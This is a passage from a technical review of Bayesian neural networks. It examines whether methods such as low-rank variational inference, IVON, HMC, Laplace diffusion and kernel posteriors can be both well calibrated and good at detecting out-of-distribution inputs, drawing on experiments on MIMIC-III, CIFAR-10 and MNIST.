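Each entry of $A$ and $B$ has its own independent Gaussian. A layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs has 16,384 weights, but at rank $r = 15$ its two factors have only 3,840 entries. All the probability lies on matrices of rank $r$ or less, which have zero volume in the space of all matrices. This is what "singular" means in the title.

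The weights are correlated even though the factors' entries are independent. Since $W_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{jk}$, two weights in the same row share the entries $A_{ik}$, and their covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(W_{ij}, W_{ij'}) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \text{Var}(A_{ik})\, \mathbb{E}[B_{jk}]\, \mathbb{E}[B_{j'k}].$$

Ordinary mean-field inference, which Toure and Stephens call full-rank, sets this covariance to zero.

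Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid AB^\top)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $p$ is the prior over the factors. If the KL weight $\beta$ is very small, the posterior shrinks towards a single weight setting and mutual information falls towards zero. A larger $\beta$ keeps the posterior wide, which generally helps detection but can hurt the fit. The rank matters too. On hospital records, higher ranks generally improved detection and worsened calibration.

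The experiments cover three datasets. For MIMIC-III, which contains records of intensive-care patients, the task is to predict death, and the OOD data are records of newborns. For the Beijing dataset, the task is to forecast air pollution one hour ahead, and the OOD data come from Guangzhou. For SST-2, the OOD inputs are news articles. The table gives averages over four or five training runs. The rank-1 method keeps a fixed weight matrix and multiplies its rows and columns by random factors.

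| Method | MIMIC-III NLL | MIMIC-III AUROC | Beijing ECE | Beijing AUROC | SST-2 NLL | SST-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (5 members) | 0.300 | 0.738 | 0.317 | 0.730 | 0.434 | 0.657 |
| Full-rank | 0.401 | 0.770 | 0.111 | 0.492 | 0.552 | 0.622 |
| Low-rank | 0.433 | 0.802 | 0.114 | 0.710 | 0.527 | 0.640 |
| Rank-1 | 0.317 | 0.705 | 0.307 | 0.580 | 0.507 | 0.613 |
| SWAG | 0.359 | 0.634 | 0.216 | 0.585 | 0.556 | 0.613 |

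On MIMIC-III, the low-rank model has the best AUROC for out-of-distribution detection but the worst NLL. NLL reflects both calibration and how well a model ranks patients by their risk of death. The ensemble ranks them better than the low-rank model (AUROC 0.929 against 0.895), which accounts for some of its lower NLL.

The training loss distorts the NLL further. Because only 8.4% of patients in the training data died, the loss gives each death 11.88 times the weight of a survival. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would predict a risk of about 52% for a patient whose true risk was 8.4%. Predicting the test data's death rate for every patient would give an NLL of 0.293, lower than that of any method in the table. The NLL gap may therefore partly reflect how much the class weights shifted each method's probabilities. Correcting the averaged predictions for the weights would not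 affect detection, which uses the mutual information of the original samples.

Toure and Stephens chose the ranks after a search that compared NLL with AUROC for detecting newborns, so the choice seems to have drawn on the OOD data. In that search, which used shorter training and fewer samples, the selected ranks gave an AUROC of about 0.72 and an NLL of about 0.33. The final model, with the same ranks, had an AUROC of 0.802 and an NLL of 0.433, so the balance between the two measures depends on more than the form of the posterior. An AUROC of 0.802 is also modest for this task, because the patient's age is one of the 44 input features and should separate newborns from adults almost perfectly on its own.

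On the Beijing data, good calibration did not require poor out-of-distribution detection. The low-rank model nearly matches the full-rank model on calibration and the ensemble on detection. Comparing only the full-rank model with the ensemble would suggest a severe conflict, because the full-rank model has about a third of the ensemble's calibration error but detects Guangzhou data no better than chance.

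On this task, the ensemble's 95% prediction intervals contained the true value only 31% of the time. This is puzzling because, according to the paper's appendix, the ensemble's uncertainty includes a noise variance estimated from errors on validation data. Intervals based on that variance should cover close to 95% of true values, so the reported intervals may reflect only the differences between members. Adding the same noise variance to every prediction would widen the intervals without changing how the ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty.

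On SST-2 the ensemble leads on both measures, although the low-rank model has only 1.5 million parameters to the ensemble's 49.6 million. An ensemble of five low-rank models did better still:

| Method on SST-2 | ECE | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low-rank model | 0.166 | 0.523 | 0.638 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.066 | 0.434 | 0.658 |
| Five low-rank models | 0.054 | 0.415 | 0.731 |

The last row comes from a single run, so it is weaker evidence than the averages above it. But it is consistent with Jordahn and colleagues' finding that local uncertainty can improve both measures in small ensembles. Since averaging can't raise confidence, the large drop in ECE suggests that the individual low-rank models were overconfident. Toure and Stephens suggest that the rank constraint keeps uncertainty broad but makes predictions less sharp, but this explanation doesn't fit overconfident models well.

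These experiments can't show whether a BNN detects unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary network. For MIMIC-III and SST-2, the detection score is mutual information, so the single deterministic network gets an AUROC of 0.500 by construction. It might have done much better if scored by the entropy of its predictions. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Raina and Schmah, an ordinary network scored by entropy clearly beat a BNN scored by mutual information. They attribute the BNN's poor result to its simple Gaussian prior, because mutual information worked well on MNIST with a more flexible prior. However, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments also used different networks and training data.

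### Variational training of larger networks

IVON (improved variational online Newton) learns a Gaussian mean and variance for every weight during training, with little more computation than ordinary training. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Jordahn and colleagues, it followed the same pattern as the methods fitted after training. A single IVON network had a lower NLL than the MAP network (0.953 against 1.022), but 20 IVON networks had a higher NLL than 20 MAP networks (0.785 against 0.755). IVON was also harder to get working. On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, its accuracy was two percentage points below that of the MAP network, perhaps because Jordahn and colleagues did little tuning.

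*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) compares IVON with CBOpt, a family of methods based on possibility theory, which combines alternatives by taking their maximum instead of their sum. CBOpt matched or beat IVON on most measures, both on familiar data and in OOD detection. In the larger experiments, however, IVON and MC dropout had better ECE because they average several predictions per input. Combining CBOpt with MC dropout kept the dropout network's performance on familiar data and improved its OOD detection. The conflict in ECE may therefore come from how the methods make predictions rather than from what they learn.

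In IVON's results on CIFAR-100, averaging over weight samples instead of using only the mean weights improved calibration but left the OOD detection results unchanged to three decimal places. ECE fell from 0.092 to 0.071, and NLL fell from 1.521 to 1.458.

A posterior with a single overall width has to use it for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, use two widths instead. Their Gaussian has the covariance

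$$\Sigma = \sigma_{\text{ker}}^2 P + \sigma_{\text{im}}^2 (I - P),$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions in weight space that leave the likelihood of the training labels unchanged to first order. The width $\sigma_{\text{im}}$ mainly affects uncertainty on the training data, and $\sigma_{\text{ker}}$ affects uncertainty elsewhere. By contrast, Fadel and colleagues found that IVON tends to learn nearly the same variance for every weight, which in practice gives it roughly one width.

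Variational inference sets both widths during training. If steps along the directions in $P$ left the training predictions exactly unchanged, the best value of $\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2$ would be the prior variance, regardless of $\sigma_{\text{im}}^2$. Changing the prior variance could then change disagreement on unfamiliar inputs without affecting the fit. In a real network, long steps along these directions change the training predictions, so this separation is only approximate.

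### Where the two measures conflict

The table collects the main comparisons. "Familiar data" refers to NLL or ECE, depending on which the experiment reports.

| Comparison | Dataset | Familiar data | OOD detection | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding SWAG or Laplace to one network | CIFAR-100 | Better | Better | No |
| Adding SWAG or Laplace to each of 10 or 20 members | CIFAR-100 | Worse | Slightly better | Yes |
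| Low-rank BNN instead of an ensemble | MIMIC-III | Worse | Better | Yes |
| Low-rank BNN instead of an ensemble | SST-2 | Worse | Slightly worse | No |
| Full-rank BNN instead of an ensemble | Beijing | Better | Worse | Yes |
| Low-rank BNN instead of a full-rank one | Beijing | About the same | Better | No |
| Five low-rank BNNs instead of one | SST-2 | Better | Better | No |
| CBOpt instead of IVON | Larger experiments | Worse ECE, otherwise better | Better | In part |

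Comparing the low-rank model with the ensemble shows the conflict on one dataset but not on another, just as comparing the tubular method with linearised Laplace showed it on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. The form of the approximation alone therefore doesn't determine whether there is a conflict. Tuning may matter as much. For example, the KL weight for MIMIC-III was about 800 times that for SST-2, though differences in implementation could make the two values hard to compare. A heavier KL penalty would push the results towards better detection and a worse fit, as observed.

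### Fine-tuned language models

Large language models have too many weights for most of these methods. Researchers instead often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each pretrained matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

Bayesian versions put a distribution over $A$, $B$ or both. The factorisation resembles that of Toure and Stephens, but here only the correction is uncertain.

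Most research on Bayesian fine-tuning can't show whether calibration and detection conflict, because it doesn't test OOD detection. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test as multiple-choice questions scored by accuracy, ECE and NLL. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), for example, compares methods on the language model Llama-2-7B by accuracy and ECE. Its method had an average ECE of 5.0%, close to the 4.8% of a Laplace approximation, and was 1.8 percentage points more accurate.

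The usual setup has weaknesses even as a test of calibration. Samplawski and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly improved accuracy on some of the standard datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy rose only from 91.2% to 91.8%. In such cases Bayesian fine-tuning is effectively a compute-intensive form of recalibration, and simple temperature scaling was often competitive with it. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the differences between methods shrank as the training set grew.

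Their benchmark adds harder tasks and tests on shifted data. In one task, the model learns to evaluate logic circuits drawn as diagrams and can then be tested on the same kind of problem written as formulas. The formula questions still have correct answers, so this tests calibration under shift more directly than detection.

The methods in the benchmark also use different tuning rules. Training-Free Bayesianization, for example, adds random noise to the weights of a fine-tuned adapter and looks for the largest amount that keeps performance on familiar data within a set tolerance. If that tolerance applies to accuracy, the rule can leave a model underconfident, because confidence can fall a long way before the predicted answers change. The extra noise might also improve OOD detection, and the tuning rule alone would then produce an apparent trade-off between calibration and OOD detection.

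## Would a more exact posterior detect unfamiliar inputs better?

A more exact posterior would not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. Away from the training data, its uncertainty depends heavily on the prior and the architecture, and common choices of these can leave it low on OOD inputs. In a very large HMC run on CIFAR-10, samples close to the exact posterior detected OOD images slightly better than a deep ensemble but classified corrupted images much less accurately.

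### Certainty in places without data

D'Angelo and Henning argue that Bayesian inference has no intrinsic connection to OOD detection. Their simplest example is a model that allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. The data come from $g$ and cover a limited range of inputs. Once the data rule out $h$, the uncertainty disappears everywhere, including where there are no data.

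Suppose that $g(x) = 0$ and $h(x) = 1$ for all $x$, that both are equally likely at first, and that the labels are $g(x)$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Each data point then adds 0.5 on average to the log odds in favour of $g$. After 20 data points, the log odds average 10, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1 and a posterior variance of about 0.00005 at every input. This near certainty is correct inference, because only two functions were possible. But the variance is the same at every input, so its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is 0.5.

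In a Bayesian neural network, detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on whether the functions that fit the training data disagree on those inputs. Whether they disagree depends on the prior over functions, which is determined by the architecture and the prior over weights.

### Which kernels track the training data

To rule out approximation error as an explanation, D'Angelo and Henning study Gaussian processes that correspond to infinitely wide networks. In regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the exact posterior variance at a new input $x$ is the prior variance minus a reduction due to the training data, as it was for linearised Laplace:

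$$v(x) = k(x, x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x)\, k(x, x_i), \qquad \beta_i(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\big]_{ij}\, k(x, x_j).$$

The labels do not appear, so for a given kernel and noise level, only the positions of the training inputs matter.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and each training input reduces it only nearby. The sum therefore resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every training input and adds the bumps up. D'Angelo and Henning describe the resulting uncertainty as roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs, which is a good basis for detection.

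The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network has neither property. With one hidden layer, $D$ input dimensions and the variances that D'Angelo and Henning use, the prior variance is

$$k(x, x) = \frac{3}{2} + \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{2D},$$

which grows with the size of the input. The covariance between two inputs depends on their sizes and the angle between them, and it does not simply fall with distance.

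To see the effect in a small calculation, suppose there are two training inputs, at $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$, with $\ell = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.02$.

| Input | Distance to nearest training input | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 2)$ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| $(3, 1)$ | 1.4 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| $(0, 0)$ | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| $(4, 4)$ | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

With the ReLU kernel, the origin has a lower variance than $(3, 1)$, although it is twice as far from the training data. A detector based on this variance would rank the two inputs in the wrong order.

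The architecture can change this. D'Angelo and Henning show that a network with cosine activations instead of ReLUs has a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and in two dimensions its uncertainty looks much like the RBF kernel's.

### Finite networks and real images

Real networks have finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning used HMC to sample the posteriors of small ones. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinite-width network. One dataset had points on two concentric rings and none in the centre or the gap between them. A good detector should be uncertain in both empty regions, but ReLU networks were not. The pattern also held for classification, where the variance formula no longer applies.

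These examples have one or two input dimensions, and the advantage of the RBF kernel mostly disappears on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images of two MNIST digits at a time and used either the remaining digits or FashionMNIST as OOD data. They treated the two classes as regression targets of −1 and 1, which again made inference exact.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, FashionMNIST |
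|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, $\ell = 1$ | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, $\ell = 5$ | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, $\ell = 10$ | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The theory gives no reason to trust the ReLU kernel, but it detects clothing at least as well as any RBF kernel and other digits about equally well. D'Angelo and Henning explain that the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity between images. Some OOD images are closer to the training images than some test digits are, so no length scale can separate all the OOD images from the test digits.

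This makes their argument weaker in practice. The low-dimensional examples prove that exact inference does not guarantee detection, but we can't use them to predict which kernel will do better on a given image benchmark.

### A prior that improves predictions and ruins detection

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation can conflict with OOD detection. They generated 35 noisy observations of a sine wave, with inputs between 0 and 12.5, and compared the RBF kernel with a periodic kernel:

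$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{2}{\ell^2} \sin^2\frac{\pi (x - x')}{P}\right).$$

Here $P$ is the period. Moving $x$ by a whole number of periods leaves $k(x, x_i)$ unchanged for every training input, so by the variance formula $v(x + mP) = v(x)$ for every integer $m$. The training inputs cover almost two full periods, so the variance is low along the entire line, even a thousand periods from the data. With the RBF kernel, the variance instead returns to its prior value within a few length scales of the last data point.

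| Kernel | Test error (mean squared) | Log marginal likelihood | Does variance rise away from the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.029 | −27.6 | Yes |
| Periodic | 0.014 | −23.5 | No |

The difference in log marginal likelihood means the data are about 58 times as probable under the periodic prior. Someone who chose between the priors by marginal likelihood or test error would therefore pick the one that cannot detect OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning see a general tension between predicting well and detecting OOD inputs, because prior knowledge improves predictions by ruling functions out, while high uncertainty away from the data requires many different functions to remain possible.

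This conflict is between accuracy and detection rather than calibration and detection, because D'Angelo and Henning compared the two models' test error but not their calibration. If the true function is a random draw from the periodic prior and the noise level is correct, the exact posterior's intervals have the right coverage on average at every input, however distant. The model would then be calibrated everywhere but still unable to tell near inputs from far ones. Recalibration can remove many of the apparent conflicts in earlier experiments, but not this one, because rescaling the variance does not change the ranking of inputs by variance.

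The low variance is a fault only if the variance is used to detect inputs from outside the training distribution. If the function is periodic, predictions a thousand periods away from the training data are still good, and a user who wants to know when to trust them has no reason to reject them. Li and colleagues draw this distinction between uncertainty about labels and out-of-distribution detection.

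### Sampling from regions of low uncertainty

A benchmark can only include a few OOD datasets out of endlessly many possible ones. D'Angelo and Henning propose working in the opposite direction, by generating inputs on which the model is certain and checking whether they resemble the training data. In one version, they draw inputs with probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\sqrt{v(x)}\,/\,T\big),$$

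where a smaller $T$ concentrates the samples where the uncertainty is lowest. A statistical measure of the difference between two samples could then replace inspection by eye.

The periodic model would fail this test, since it would produce inputs from all along the line. The MNIST experiment shows that the test is also stricter than a benchmark. The infinitely wide ReLU network had an AUROC of 0.995 on FashionMNIST, but when D'Angelo and Henning searched two-dimensional slices of image space for the points where its uncertainty was lowest, the images there hardly resembled digits.

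The test is harder to use in many dimensions. With an RBF kernel, the standard deviation lies between 0 and 1, so at $T = 1$ a sample is at most 2.7 times as likely to fall in a familiar region as in an unfamiliar region of the same volume. Unfamiliar images fill almost all of image space, so nearly every sample would be unfamiliar. A much smaller $T$ would fix this in principle, but the rare familiar regions would then be difficult to find.

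### What large HMC runs found

D'Angelo and Henning point out that a good AUROC doesn't show that an approximation is close to the posterior unless we know how well the exact posterior performs on the same OOD data. The best evidence on the exact posterior's performance comes from a CIFAR-10 experiment by Izmailov and colleagues. They drew 720 HMC samples for a 20-layer network, which took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. They used maximum softmax probability to compare these samples with an ensemble of 50 networks and two specialised detectors. One detector is ODIN, and the other measures how far an input's features are from those of the training classes using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features.

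| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC detected unfamiliar inputs slightly better than the deep ensemble, but the difference was clear only on SVHN, where the specialised detectors did far better than both. The Bayesian methods and the ensemble had similar expected calibration errors, and a single network had the highest. HMC tended to be underconfident, and the deep ensemble and mean-field variational inference were the best calibrated.

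Going from the ensemble to a more exact posterior therefore improved detection a little and, if anything, worsened calibration. David's explanation for his CIFAR-100 results instead predicts that a closer fit to the posterior improves calibration and harms detection. The differences are small and the detection results have no error bars, so this is weak evidence that a more exact posterior improves detection but worsens calibration, though it does count against David's explanation.

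The experiment did not test the disagreement scores, which might perform poorly. Izmailov and colleagues found test images for which the probability of the true label switched between near 1 and near 0 across HMC samples. The average over such samples can be well calibrated, but mutual information would be high, so a detector using it would flag these familiar images.

Researchers also cannot prove that HMC has reached the true posterior. By a standard convergence test, three separate chains gave similar predictions for about 91% of the class probabilities on CIFAR-10, but some weights clearly differed between chains.

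### Why exact averaging fails on corrupted images

The HMC samples did surprisingly badly on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with corruptions such as noise and blur. The table shows how far each method's predicted probabilities were from HMC's, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged over uncorrupted test images). SGLD and cyclical SGHMC are samplers that need less computation than HMC and estimate gradients from small batches of data.

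| Method | Distance from HMC | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 0.074 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 0.099 | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| SGLD | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

HMC is among the most accurate methods on clean images but the least accurate on corrupted ones. On the strongest version of a corruption that makes images blocky, HMC was 44% accurate and a MAP network was 69% accurate.

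*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces the failure to weights that the training data do not constrain. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights attached to them do not affect the training predictions. The posterior for those weights is therefore the same as the prior. MAP training sets them to zero because weight decay penalises any other value, whereas HMC samples them from the prior. If 100 of these pixels change from 0 to 1 and each weight has a prior variance of 0.01, the input to every first-layer unit under HMC gains random variation with a variance of 1.

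The same happens in any direction of input space along which the training data do not vary, and a similar result holds for the small patches that convolutional layers process. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average MAP solutions. SWAG and MC dropout also stay close to MAP training.

The random weights should make detection easier in these cases. They differ from sample to sample, so the samples should disagree more when the corner pixels light up, whereas a MAP network ignores those pixels. This is a prediction, because the experiments in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* measure accuracy under shift, not detection. If it is right, the same random weights that make corrupted images harder to classify also make them easier to flag.

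The proposed remedy is a different prior for the first layer,

$$p(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha S + \epsilon I),$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In directions where the training inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the sampled weights stay near zero, as in MAP training. This made BNNs considerably more accurate on corrupted images, though still worse than MAP on some corruptions. It would presumably also remove the extra disagreement, which would be another case of D'Angelo and Henning's conflict between generalisation and detection.

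### Newer samplers

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) starts a fast sampler from each member of a deep ensemble. The method runs up to ten times faster than an earlier one based on a self-tuning form of HMC, but it introduces a small bias, which the authors limit through the step size. On FashionMNIST, it reduced the ensemble's NLL from 0.486 to 0.430 for a network with 7,452 weights and from 0.227 to 0.216 for one with 61,706. For one of the film-review classifiers, the NLL stayed at 0.544.

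For larger datasets, *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) adapts the sampler to small batches of data, which leaves some further bias. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) applies a version of this sampler to deep ensembles on 30 tabular datasets. Log predictive density improved by an average of 0.07% to 0.42%, depending on network and training set size. With another sampler, the change ranged from a gain of 0.12% to a loss of 1.12%. Sampling around the members of a good ensemble therefore seems to change the fit to familiar data very little.

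The main results of these studies concern that fit and leave the effect on OOD detection open. A theoretical result suggests the prior will matter a great deal. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) drew up to 10 million samples per network and found that the posterior distribution of most individual weights looks more like the prior in larger networks. Larger networks have more flat directions, and the posterior keeps the prior's full variance along them, as the Laplace Gaussian does.

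Some of this variance does not affect predictions, because some weight changes leave the output the same for every input, as in the earlier network $f(x) = w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_2 x)$. Where flat directions do change the output on new inputs, the prior determines how much the samples disagree on those inputs. A more exact sampler would reproduce the prior's effect more faithfully, whether or not that effect helps detection.

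### How much the weight prior matters

D'Angelo and Henning used HMC to fit the same network to one-dimensional data with two Gaussian priors, one with a fixed variance for every weight and one with the variance divided by the width of the layer. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different because each unit adds up the contributions of all the units in the layer before it. With one hidden layer of 100 units, the fixed variance makes the hidden layer's contribution to the prior variance of the output 100 times as large as the scaled variance does.

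The choice of prior often matters much less on familiar data. When Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC with three families of priors on film reviews, the ECE was between 0.024 and 0.029 and the accuracy between 86.3% and 86.9%. They also found that a wide range of prior variances worked well. These findings are compatible with D'Angelo and Henning's, because results on test data from the training distribution are weak evidence of how the posterior behaves elsewhere. Tuning on such data can therefore leave the prior's effect on OOD inputs largely to chance.

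Fortuin and colleagues measured both calibration and out-of-distribution detection, using a sampler that uses small batches. Their heavy-tailed priors produced a conflict between the two on FashionMNIST but not on MNIST. On MNIST, the priors worsened calibration (measured on rotated digits) for the same type of fully connected network and left detection about the same. Accuracy generally improved on both datasets.

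The results also depended on the posterior temperature $T$, which is separate from the temperature in temperature scaling. Tempering replaces the posterior with $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})^{1/T}$, which is narrower than the true posterior when $T$ is below 1. Lowering $T$ had no consistent effect on calibration or detection. It improved calibration and worsened detection for convolutional networks trained on FashionMNIST, did the opposite for a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and worsened both on MNIST.

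Nearby weights in a trained convolutional filter tend to have similar values, and Fortuin and colleagues built this correlation into a Gaussian prior. On CIFAR-10 at low temperatures, it gave considerably better calibration and OOD detection than the other priors they tested. This supports the most hopeful reply to D'Angelo and Henning, that a poor prior can be replaced. But choosing a better one is difficult, since even methods that impose a chosen prior directly on the functions need the user to specify in advance the region of inputs where it should hold.

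## Can one model be good at both?

One network can be good at both calibration and OOD detection. The approach that takes the least compute is to use recalibrated probabilities for predictions and a separate score for detection. Reshaping the posterior and training on outliers have also improved both in some experiments. Putting a prior on functions mostly shifts the conflict to the choice of where the prior applies, and rejecting difficult inputs mostly shifts it to the inputs that get no answer.

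### Letting the posterior follow the loss surface

Sampled Laplace fits badly because its Gaussian spreads along straight lines, while the weights that fit the data lie on curved surfaces. Laplace diffusion, the remedy of Roy and colleagues, replaces the single draw from the Gaussian with a random walk. The walk starts at the MAP estimate and recomputes the curvature at every step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sqrt{h}\,\big(G_{w_t} + \delta I\big)^{-1/2}\, \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

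Here $h$ is the step size, and the walk ends after $1/h$ steps. If the curvature were the same everywhere, the end points would have exactly the Laplace distribution. In a real network the curvature changes, so the walk changes direction to follow the surface. Every weight sample takes many steps, each with new curvature calculations.

An exact random walk on a curved surface also has a drift term, which Roy and colleagues leave out. Leaving it out would shrink the output of the earlier network $f(x) = w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_2 x)$ with $\delta = 1$ by about a third over a full walk, however small the steps. That is still better than a single draw from the Gaussian, which shrinks the output by nearly half on average.

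The table compares the three methods. AUROC is the average over three OOD datasets for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and over CIFAR-100 and SVHN for CIFAR-10.

| Training data | Method | Confidence | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Sampled Laplace | 0.589 | 0.146 | 1.176 | 0.490 |
| MNIST | Linearised Laplace | 0.968 | 0.926 | 0.117 | 0.713 |
| MNIST | Laplace diffusion | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.022 | 0.820 |
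| FashionMNIST | Sampled Laplace | 0.618 | 0.098 | 1.295 | 0.493 |
| FashionMNIST | Linearised Laplace | 0.897 | 0.862 | 0.207 | 0.623 |
| FashionMNIST | Laplace diffusion | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.141 | 0.750 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sampled Laplace | 0.843 | 0.717 | 0.422 | 0.645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linearised Laplace | 0.951 | 0.863 | 0.222 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace diffusion | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.155 | 0.855 |

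Diffusion has the best Brier score and the best AUROC on all three datasets, and its average confidence is closest to its accuracy. It is clearly better at detection on the two simple datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the difference is within the error ranges.

The table omits ECE because four of the nine reported values, including the one for linearised Laplace on MNIST, are impossible under the standard definition. The NLL of 0.001 reported for Diffusion on FashionMNIST is also wrong. Diffusion misclassified 9.4% of the images, and the true label of a misclassified image has a predicted probability of at most 0.5, so the NLL must be at least 0.065.

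The comparison may be unfair to linearised Laplace, because all the methods used the same prior precision. Linearised Laplace reached only 92.6% accuracy on MNIST, while another method built on the same kind of network reached 98.7%, so a narrower Gaussian would probably have helped.

Even so, the results count against David's explanation for his CIFAR-100 experiment. Like his tubular method, diffusion drops linearisation in order to follow the posterior more closely, yet it detected SVHN images no worse than linearised Laplace did. The large gap between the sampled and linearised predictions also shows that these baselines, unlike his, were applied to more than the last layer.

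### Keeping the training outputs fixed

A simpler way to reshape the posterior is to keep only the weight directions that leave every training output unchanged to first order. In linear algebra these directions form the kernel of the Jacobian, which has nothing to do with the kernel of a Gaussian process. If $J$ stacks the Jacobians of all the training inputs, the kernel posterior is

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\big(w_{\text{MAP}},\; \delta^{-1}(I - P)\big), \qquad P = J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} J.$$

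The matrix $P$ projects onto the directions that change the training outputs, and the posterior has no variance in those directions. This posterior is essentially the two-width Gaussian of Fadel and colleagues with a width of zero for the training data. It is also the exact posterior for a linearised network that perfectly fits noise-free training labels.

With linearised predictions, the logit variance is zero at every training input. In the earlier two-weight model, the variance falls from 0.04 to 0 at the familiar input and stays at 1 at the unfamiliar one. Changing $\delta$ multiplies all the variances by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs by variance stays the same. Using variance as the out-of-distribution score therefore removes the conflict over the width of the Gaussian.

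The difficulty is size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten logits for each, so $J J^\top$ has 250 billion entries. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2025), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, avoid building it by using alternating projections:

1. Draw a random vector of weight changes from the prior.
2. Remove the part that changes the outputs for one small batch of training images. For 32 images, this requires inverting a matrix of only 320 by 320 entries.
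3. Do the same for each of the other batches in turn.
4. Repeat the whole pass until the vector hardly changes, then add it to the MAP estimate.

The passes must be repeated because correcting for one batch can partly undo the correction for another. If two batches each confine the vector to a line in a plane and the lines cross at 60 degrees, each pass leaves a quarter of the remaining error. At 10 degrees it leaves 97%, so convergence is slow when batches impose similar constraints. For a network with far more weights than training outputs, ten passes take about as much compute as ten epochs of training and use a similar amount of memory to training.

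The kernel posterior does little for calibration. It barely changes predictions on familiar inputs, so it can't correct their overconfidence either. On CIFAR-10, the MAP network and the kernel posterior both had an accuracy of 89.4%, an average confidence of 95.2% and an NLL of 0.422. The two were nearly identical on MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN too. (The ECE and Brier scores from this experiment are unusable. A classifier with ten classes that is right 89.4% of the time has a Brier score of at most about 1.0, but the reported value is 1.698.)

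A version that needs less computation preserves only the loss on each training example instead of all ten outputs. This leaves the weights free to move in many more directions, including some that change the predictions. On CIFAR-10, the NLL rose to 2.643 and average confidence fell to 70.1%, well below the accuracy of 85.5%.

### Computing the variance without samples

For detection, a user needs only the variance at each test input, not samples of the weights. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions constrained by the training data. With $\delta = 1$, the total variance over the logits is

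$$s(x) = \lVert J(x) \rVert^2 - \lVert J(x)\, U \rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how sensitive the outputs are to all weight changes. The second subtracts the sensitivity to changes that the data rule out.

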